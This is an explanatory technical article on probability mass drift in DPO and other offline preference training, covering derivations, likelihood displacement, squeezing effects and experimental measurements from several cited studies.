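# Probability mass drift in offline preference training and its control by on-policy sampling

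## What does preference training do to a model's output probabilities?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one judged better by people or another model, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give, and these probabilities sum to one, so an update that raises the probability of some responses must lower that of others. Probability mass drift is the unintended movement of probability to responses that the preference data neither favour nor contain. Much of the research on it compares Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, with methods that keep sampling new responses from the model as it changes.

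### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The results are all positive and sum to one. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues set out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026):

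$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are its tokens, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Researchers call the distribution $\pi_\theta$ a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The current policy is the model at a given training step.

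A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in ten billion, even though every token was likely. Researchers therefore add the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities, which gives about −21 for this response.

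The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. The first softmax divides a total probability of one among the possible first tokens. The next divides each first token's share among the possible second tokens, and so on. Once every response has ended, the shares of the finished responses still add up to one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the partition function of a policy, meaning the sum that would normalise it, is always 1.

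The total probability is therefore fixed, but training cannot adjust each response's probability independently. All responses share the parameters $\theta$, so an update computed from one response also changes the probabilities of many others, including ones nobody has ever written down. Normalisation guarantees that the gains and losses balance, but it does not determine which responses gain.

### From demonstrations to preferences

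*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised finetuning, preference finetuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics. In supervised finetuning, which comes first, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of each token in those responses. They then usually freeze a copy of the resulting model. This copy is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and developers use it to measure how far the model moves during preference training.

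Demonstrations contain no bad examples. A preference pair does: it consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn from pairs one needs an account of how judgments arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the difference in reward:

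$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The model is a simplification that rules out circular preferences. Swamy and colleagues point out that it is not a reasonable assumption when a dataset pools the judgments of many raters, though they and most others still adopt it.

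### Reward, and a penalty for moving away

The standard goal of preference training is a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty weighted by the positive number $\beta$. The penalty matters because, in practice, training uses a learned estimate of the reward, which is reliable only for responses similar to those used to fit it.

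The divergence in the penalty is the reverse KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. The forward KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over responses sampled from the reference policy. (Supervised finetuning also minimises a forward KL divergence, with the training data in place of the reference policy.) Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data* that evaluating the reverse divergence requires fresh samples from the policy in training, while samples drawn in advance from the reference policy suffice for the forward one.

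A small example shows how much the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and training raises the probability of the second from 1% under the reference policy to 50%. The reverse divergence is then 1.61 and the forward divergence 0.64. If the second response starts at 0.01% instead, the reverse divergence rises to 3.91, but the forward divergence rises only to 0.69 and would stay below 0.70 however rare the response was at the start. The forward divergence changes so little because it is an average over samples from the reference policy, which hardly ever contain the second response.

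### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can pursue this goal without fitting a separate reward model. Their derivation begins by asking which policy would be best if the reward were known. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

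Rearranging the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With $\beta = 0.5$, a weaker penalty, they are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

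For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human judgment in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy alone. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the recorded judgments by maximum likelihood. The resulting loss is

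$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

with the average running over the pairs in the dataset. The quantity $m_\theta$ is the margin: the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, each measured relative to the reference policy. When training starts from the reference policy the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default value in the original experiments, a margin of 10 brings the loss down to 0.31. To get there the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

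Each training step follows the gradient of this loss,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Gradient descent on the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The downward push is called the negative gradient. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ scales both pushes. It starts at one half and shrinks as the margin $m_\theta$ grows, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute less to the gradient.

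Cancelling $Z(x)$ reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also removes the only term in the derivation that summed over all responses. The softmax still keeps the policy normalised, but the loss for each pair depends on the policy only through the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The loss can therefore fall even while both responses lose probability, and it has no term for any other response.

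### What the equivalence with reward modelling assumes

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the policy against it. The derivation assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. A softmax technically satisfies the second condition because it never outputs an exact zero, though the probabilities can be extremely small.

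Swamy and colleagues give three conditions under which the two procedures provably reach the same solution when the policies are neural networks. Both procedures must reach their exact optimum. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions, where a policy's reward function is the one its log-probabilities imply. And the network must be able to represent the best of all possible policies. Under these conditions, the result holds however few preference pairs there are and however little of the response space they cover.

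When the condition on matching sets is relaxed, either DPO or RLHF can do better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives two examples where the reward model is more expressive than the policy. In one, DPO learns a constant reward and returns the reference policy unchanged, while RLHF finds a better policy. In the other, RLHF overshoots and DPO does better. Both examples are tiny and artificial, so they provide little evidence about how often either result occurs in a large model.

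Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF-optimal policy to give the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. This condition may not hold. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the chosen response's odds against the rejected one by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the rejected response is still about 14 times as likely.

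The arithmetic is right, but the result probably doesn't count against the equivalence. The substitution into the Bradley-Terry model needs only reward differences, and the formula recovers those whichever response $\pi^*$ favours. Yang and colleagues also grant that RLHF arrives at the same inverted ranking, as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. Their example is better read as a warning that a policy with a positive margin can still produce the rejected response most of the time. A positive margin means only that the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference policy did.

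None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the various methods would find identical policies only with full data coverage and infinite computation. In real training runs, DPO and reinforcement learning produce different policies.

### The route through reinforcement learning

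RLHF starts from the same pairs. Developers first train a reward model to predict the recorded judgments under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is typically the finetuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The policy then generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy, usually with the KL penalty subtracted from the score. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, each sampled response contributes the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its normalised reward. This raises the probability of responses that score above the batch average and lowers the probability of those that score below it, so reinforcement learning has a negative gradient too. REINFORCE discards each sample after one update, whereas Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) saves computation by using the same sample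 for several updates. PPO also limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed too much since they were generated. As Tajwar and colleagues emphasise, the scores come from a reward model trained on the fixed pairs, so the new responses add no new human judgments.

### Offline and off-policy are different things

Preference data are offline if the set of pairs was complete before training began, and online if new responses keep arriving during training. Data are on-policy if the responses are samples from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Writers on preference training often use "offline" and "off-policy" interchangeably. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two explicitly in their survey and base their classification on who wrote the responses.

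The DPO loss accepts any pair of responses from any source. So does the loss of IPO, a related method that pulls the margin towards a fixed target. This let Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind use the IPO loss throughout their experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* and change only the source of the responses. The responses came from a fixed dataset in the offline runs and from the current policy in the online runs.

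Preference data can be both offline and on-policy at the start of training. In the standard DPO recipe, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, have them labelled, and then train a policy that starts out identical to the reference policy. The dataset is offline because it is fixed before training begins. At the first training step it is also exactly on-policy, because the policy being trained is still identical to the one that generated the responses. After one update the data are no longer exactly on-policy, and the gap widens as the policy continues to change.

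The original DPO experiments used preference data from three kinds of source. For a task on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues finetuned a GPT-2 model, sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings, and made six pairs from each set of four. These pairs were initial-policy data in the strict sense. For summarisation, they used existing judgments on the output of a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unidentified language model. All three datasets were offline, and only the first was on-policy at any point. When no suitable starting model existed, they first finetuned a model on the chosen responses to narrow the gap between the reference policy and the model that had generated the data.

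*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared the probabilities that models assigned to their own responses and to the dataset's responses. Every initial model in the study tended to assign higher probability to its own responses. At the start of preference training, a model therefore usually assigns lower probability to a pair of responses taken from a dataset than to a pair it generated itself.

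Training data can be sampled once, at every step, or at intervals in between. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this range with a single number $s$, the count of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. With $s = 1$, every response comes from the latest policy. They also ran DPO with $s$ at 5, 10 and 100. Their offline condition corresponds to an infinite $s$. The generating model then matches the trained one only before the first step, so this is the same as the initial-policy case. Tang and colleagues similarly note that training on data close to the starting policy essentially mimics the first stage of an online algorithm.

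The opposite combination, online and off-policy, is common in large-scale reinforcement learning. PPO becomes mildly off-policy whenever it makes a second update from the same sample. Asynchronous systems are off-policy by design. The technical report *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system in which one group of processors generates responses while another trains the model. The first group keeps using the previous version of the model because it would sit idle if it had to wait for each new one. In the simplest arrangement, version 1 of the model trains on responses from version 0.

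## What is probability mass drift, and how is it measured?

Probability mass drift is an unintended shift in the probability of responses during preference training. Developers who train on a preference pair also want to affect responses outside it. Unseen responses that share the merits of the chosen one should become more likely, and those that share the faults of the rejected one should become less likely. A gain in probability for a paraphrase of the chosen response is therefore ordinary generalisation, even if the paraphrase is not in the dataset, while a gain for a wrong answer that appears in no pair is drift. The boundary is not sharp, because somebody has to judge which unseen responses the data implicitly favour.

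### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose that for some prompt the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.30, the rejected response 0.20, and all other responses together 0.50, and that the other responses are all worse than the chosen one. One training run ends with these three probabilities at 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78, and another ends with them at 0.70, 0.07 and 0.23.

Both trained policies make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.5 times. Both therefore have a margin of $\log(10/1.5)$, or about 1.90, and with $\beta = 0.1$ their DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. But only the policy that ended at 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78 has drifted. Its chosen response lost a third of its probability, and the other responses gained 0.28, with 0.18 coming from the rejected response and 0.10 from the chosen one.

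Many other outcomes give the same loss. If the chosen response ends with probability $c$ and the rejected one with $c/10$, the other responses have a total probability of $1 - 1.1c$, and the loss is 0.60 for every possible $c$. The other responses gain probability whenever $c$ is below about 0.45. For example, a policy that ends with 0.40 on the chosen response, 0.04 on the rejected one and 0.56 on the others has also drifted, even though the chosen response became more likely. Both gains came from the probability that the rejected response lost.

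### Names for overlapping phenomena

The best-known term in this area is likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The policy at 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78 meets this definition, but the policy at 0.40, 0.04 and 0.56 does not, so drift can occur without displacement. The reverse is also possible if the chosen response loses probability to its paraphrases.

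*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) uses a narrower term, "probability displacement", for DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response to zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists likelihood displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

Other names describe where the lost probability ends up. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland use the term "squeezing effect" for the concentration of probability on outputs that were already most likely under the model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) applies it to cases where the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all lose probability while the top output gains. Dispersion is a natural name for the opposite pattern, in which probability spreads thinly over many responses. Either pattern can be a form of drift, provided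 the responses that gain probability are not ones the data favour.

### What each measure misses

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so researchers measure drift indirectly. The table applies the common measures to the two policies in the example. The entropy calculation assumes that "all other responses" consists of 100 equally likely responses, both before and after training.

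| Measure | Before training | Drifted policy | Intended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen response | −1.20 | −1.61 | −0.36 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −1.61 | −3.91 | −2.66 |
| Summed probability of the pair | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Entropy | 3.33 | 4.19 | 1.83 |

The **log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses** take the least compute to measure, since the model only has to score existing responses. A fall in both is a warning sign, but it doesn't show which responses gained probability. Even when the chosen response becomes more likely, probability can also move to responses outside the pair. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the question "11 × 12 = ?". The researchers sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model,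 and trained it with DPO, using the five most likely correct responses as preferred and five incorrect ones as dispreferred. They deliberately excluded the model's most likely output from the training pairs. During training, the preferred responses became more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, as intended, but the excluded output also became more likely. The researchers saw this only because they were tracking that output. The experiment used one prompt and one very small model, but it shows that the pair's log-probabilities can miss drift.

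The result also depends on when in training the measurement is made. In another run with the same model, Jian and colleagues saw the log-probability of the preferred response rise slowly at first and then decline, so measuring only early in training would have missed the decline.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tracked the log of the summed probability of the preferred and rejected responses, $\log(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. Any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. Under DPO, both responses' log-probabilities fell, the rejected one's faster, and the sum declined steadily. They interpreted this as a shift towards responses outside the training distribution.

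For long responses, the sum of the pair's probabilities is hard to interpret because the likelier response dominates it. Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one at −100, and training moves them to −110 and −115. Both moved in the intended direction, yet the log of the sum fell from −100 to about −110. A falling sum is worrying mainly when the chosen response's probability is also falling, as it was in this run. The run was also extreme, with 100 passes over a tiny dataset, and it was not repeated with another random seed, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its usual size.

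**Reverse KL divergence** averages the log-ratio over fresh samples from the trained policy, so it can include responses that are not in the dataset. Averaging over the fixed pair instead would give −1.35 for the drifted policy in the example, but a KL divergence is never negative.

But the divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, not in which direction. In the table, it is larger for the policy that did what the developers wanted. In practice, Cho and colleagues found that plain DPO and a variant with an added supervised loss on the chosen responses both moved far from the reference model, although the variant pushed the chosen probability towards 100% and plain DPO lowered it.

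**Entropy.** The entropy of a policy is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over its own samples, and it is higher when the policy spreads its probability more widely. Drift can raise or lower it. In the table, the drifted policy's entropy rises from 3.33 to 4.19 because the 100 other responses share the gain equally. If one of them held their entire combined probability of 0.78, the entropy would fall to 0.59 and the reverse KL divergence would be 3.81 instead of 0.22. Entropy also falls under the intended policy, so a change in entropy alone doesn't establish drift. When there is other evidence of drift, entropy helps distinguish squeezing from dispersion.

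**Reading sampled outputs.** The numbers above don't measure whether the responses that gained probability are any good, so a person has to read them or another model has to classify them. A sensible first step is to sort fresh samples by their log-ratio of policy to reference policy, which puts the samples whose probability grew most at the top. Sampling can still miss rare responses. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, even if its probability has grown a hundredfold.

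Reading a model's outputs for signs of drift also requires a comparison. Mouiche and Bahi print an answer from a DPO-trained model that was asked to describe the sea and repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. They also found repetition loops in models trained with their own modified loss, and they attribute the loops to the small scale of the training, although the "flat" answer looks like severe squeezing. The language model they used as a judge preferred that answer to the other one because they had instructed it to choose the one closer in meaning to a reference answer.

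Judges' preferences and test scores are evidence about quality, which can improve while the log-probabilities look bad. Cho and colleagues' small Qwen model scored 23.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, after supervised finetuning and 25.3 after DPO. Razin and colleagues infer from the general success of such training that displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction following.

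### Long responses and single tokens

A response's log-probability can fall sharply while almost no probability mass moves. A response of 100 tokens at one nat per token, where each token has probability $1/e$ (about 0.37), has a total probability of $e^{-100}$, or roughly 4 in $10^{44}$. If training drove that probability to zero, removing this response alone would free only that much for all the others. Nearly every response in a real preference dataset also has a negligible probability. The constructed example, where two responses hold half the total probability, is realistic only if each "response" stands for a large family of similar ones.

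*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests how an update on one response affects related responses, using 64 prompts. A single DPO step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses close to it in meaning, and lowered the probability of the rejected response. Unrelated responses barely changed. When the training set contained many pairs, updates from one pair also affected related responses in other pairs and interfered with them. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests the interference as a possible cause of likelihood displacement.

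Changing the probability of a single token can also move a lot of probability between responses. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a prompt begin with the same token, and training lowers that token's probability to 30%. Responses that begin differently then gain 30% of the total probability, but the log-probability of each response with the original opening falls by only 0.69 nats if the probabilities of its later tokens don't change. A fall of 50 nats spread across the later tokens of one rare response might move far less probability. The change in a response's log-probability is therefore a poor guide to how much probability moved, unless one also knows how many responses changed with it.

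### Razin and colleagues' single-token experiment

The difficulty with scale disappears if every response is one token long, because a single chosen response can hold most of the probability and researchers can see exactly which tokens gain probability. Razin and colleagues built such a case from 1,000 statements about whether the ends justify the means, taken from Persona, a dataset for testing what traits a model displays. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say the statement, and the model answered with one token.

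They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They first finetuned each model for one pass over all the prompts, with randomly drawn labels. Statements that matched the trait got "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", and the rest got "Yes" or one of four similar words. Then they ran DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of tokens for 100 steps with $\beta = 0.1$. They repeated this ten times for each pair with different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

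| Model | Preferred token over rejected token | Largest fall of preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" | None listed |
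| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants are separate tokens because they differ from the preferred token in capitalization or a leading space. The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. They all occurred while the loss was decreasing, with a single prompt and single-token responses, so the effect requires neither a large dataset nor long responses.

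Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable. The largest fall in the table is benign. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the token "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but by step 100 three variants of it had gained about 0.97 in probability between them. A user would have received the same answer, though someone who looked only at the log-probability of the chosen token would have concluded that training had failed badly.

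The catastrophic cases came from pairs whose two tokens were close in meaning, which Razin and colleagues trace to how the network represents the tokens internally. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average by step 5, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight runs they kept. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another had made it more likely to agree. This is a clear case of drift because "Yes" is not in the pair and contradicts both of its members.

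This did not last: by step 25, two variants of "No" had gained a combined probability of about 0.99, and variants of "No" still had the largest gains at step 100. The other catastrophic gains were less consistent across runs. With Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the top three gainers at step 5 in two of ten runs, and "Yeah" in one. With Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three at that step in one of five runs.

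Each fall in the table is the largest drop between any two training steps, averaged over runs, and many of these drops started from a peak that training had produced. In four of the six pairs, the preferred token was among the three biggest gainers over the full 100 steps. Those four pairs show no displacement under Razin and colleagues' formal definition, which compares the model before and after training. The exceptions are "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B.

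The temporary effects may still matter in practice. Ordinary preference training uses each pair once or a few times, not 100 times in a row, so the resulting model could be closer to the state after a few steps than to the state after 100.

Two variations of the experiment also produced drops in probability. Without the initial supervised finetuning, the drops ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, but tokens with a different meaning gained notable probability only in Gemma-2B. With the IPO loss instead of DPO, the drops ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, and "Yes" and "Sure" again gained probability in OLMo-1B when "No" was preferred to "Never". The drops are therefore widespread across these small models, but the shift to an opposite answer depends a good deal on the model and the preference pair. Razin and colleagues also report that refusals of unsafe requests dropped after DPO on full-length responses.

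### A measurement from 2026

Mouiche and Bahi measured how DPO changes the log-probabilities of full-length responses before proposing their own remedy. They trained four older models, each with at most about 7 billion parameters, on two public preference datasets. The largest drop in log-probability they report for chosen responses was in Pythia-410M, trained on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

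In that model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 on average and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45 and the loss improved. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. Together, these changes are the signs of squeezing. A fall of 11.90 makes the typical chosen response about 150,000 times less likely, but if the response has 100 tokens, the probability of each token falls by only about 11% on average.

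Mouiche and Bahi also report that the "remainder of the distribution" fell by 24.76 log units, though their results table lists 27.55. This number is the average change in log-probability for a set of probe texts, not the probability left over once the pair is subtracted. The probes include replies to other prompts and sentences with their words in random order. A model that has become less likely to produce scrambled words has not obviously got worse, so the rise in the top output's probability is better evidence of drift than the fall in the probes' probability.

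The size of the effect is uncertain even for this one model. In a separate analysis of the same model, with what they say is the same training budget, Mouiche and Bahi report the fall in chosen responses under plain DPO as 4.84 instead of 11.90. Both analyses show a fall, but this one is less than half as large.

Drift also varies widely between models. On Anthropic-HH, the chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on the other dataset, UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. The two models are about the same size, which supports Mouiche and Bahi's conclusion that scale alone does not determine squeezing. But LLaMA-7B's result may not reflect healthy training. Its rejected responses on Anthropic-HH fell by just 0.88, so its margin grew by about 0.8, against 4.2 for Qwen1.5-7B and 14.45 for Pythia-410M. A policy that has barely changed has had little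 opportunity to drift, so a fair comparison between models or training methods would measure drift at the same margin.

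## Why can a preferred response lose probability while the loss falls?

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. But the gradient also contains a term that pushes up the chosen response's probability at every step, so that probability can fall only if something outweighs this term. The main candidate is parameter sharing. Both responses depend on the same model parameters, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

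### What one update does to both responses

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response with respect to the model's parameters. A gradient step on one pair moves the parameters by $k(g_w - g_l)$, where $k = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ is a positive number and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the log-probabilities change by approximately

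$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) = k\big(|g_w|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = k\big(g_w\cdot g_l - |g_l|^2\big).$$

The margin therefore changes by $k|g_w - g_l|^2$, which is never negative. A small enough step widens the margin whether the individual responses gain or lose probability.

The term $|g_w|^2$ is the effect of pushing the chosen response up. The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures the coupling between the two responses, and it is large when their gradients point in similar directions. The chosen response loses probability exactly when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $|g_w|^2$, which requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient. Suppose $g_w = (1,0)$, $g_l = (2,1)$ and $k = 1$. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −3, so the margin grows by 2. If the two gradients trade places, the changes are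 +3 and +1. The margin still grows by 2, and since the loss for this pair depends only on the margin, it is the same in both cases.

The same algebra, with a different $k$, applies to IPO and any other loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, as long as the loss still falls when the difference grows.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, computed the inner product of the two gradients for pairs in the UltraFeedback test set, using Llama 3-8B after supervised finetuning. It was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. A positive product is necessary for a step on a pair to lower the probability of its chosen response, but it is not sufficient, because the product must exceed $|g_w|^2$.

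Their averages suggest that most of the coupling at the start of training is too weak to lower the chosen response's probability. If the finetuned model was also the reference policy, the mean inner product was a little under a fifth of the mean squared length of the rejected response's gradient. Chosen responses with gradients of similar length would then gain probability on average from the first step on their own pair. Yet the average log-probability of chosen responses fell over training, even on test data. That drop would have to come from a minority of strongly coupled pairs, from effects between pairs, or from later in training.

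They also weakened the downward push by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor below one. In Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, this made the chosen responses more likely than plain DPO did and reduced the margin, as the coupling account predicts.

Yang and colleagues attribute the coupling to the responses in a pair often being so similar. In one UltraFeedback pair they show, both responses describe Dan getting a coke out of a cooler in almost the same words. In another, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." Nearly identical pairs can make the preferred response lose probability, though exactly identical pairs have no effect under DPO because the two gradients cancel.

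### The single-token theorem

Razin and colleagues analyzed the coupling in the last layer of a language model. There the network represents the text so far as a vector $h$, the hidden state. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $u_v$, and the token's score is the inner product $u_v\cdot h$. To make the analysis tractable, they assume that training can change $h$ freely, although in a real network $h$ is the output of many layers. They also assume infinitesimally small training steps.

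With one prompt and one pair of single-token responses, training moves the hidden state $h$ along $u_w - u_l$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This is because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to $h$ is its unembedding minus the probability-weighted average unembedding, and the average cancels in the difference between the two tokens' gradients. The move changes the score of every other token $v$ in proportion to $u_v\cdot(u_w - u_l)$. Tokens outside the pair gain most if their unembeddings point in that direction, whether or not their meaning is close to the chosen token's.

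The rate at which the chosen token's log-probability changes is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_w = k\Big[S - (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,u_w\cdot u_l - \sum_{v\neq w,l}\pi_v\,u_v\cdot(u_w-u_l)\Big],$$

$$S = (1-\pi_w)|u_w|^2 + \pi_l|u_l|^2 + (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)|h|^2.$$

Here $\pi_w$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_v$ are the tokens' current probabilities, and $k$ is again positive. $S$ is never negative, so only the other two terms can cause a fall. The product $u_w\cdot u_l$ is large when the model represents the chosen and rejected tokens similarly. The sum is large when tokens that already have high probability lie in the direction $u_w - u_l$.

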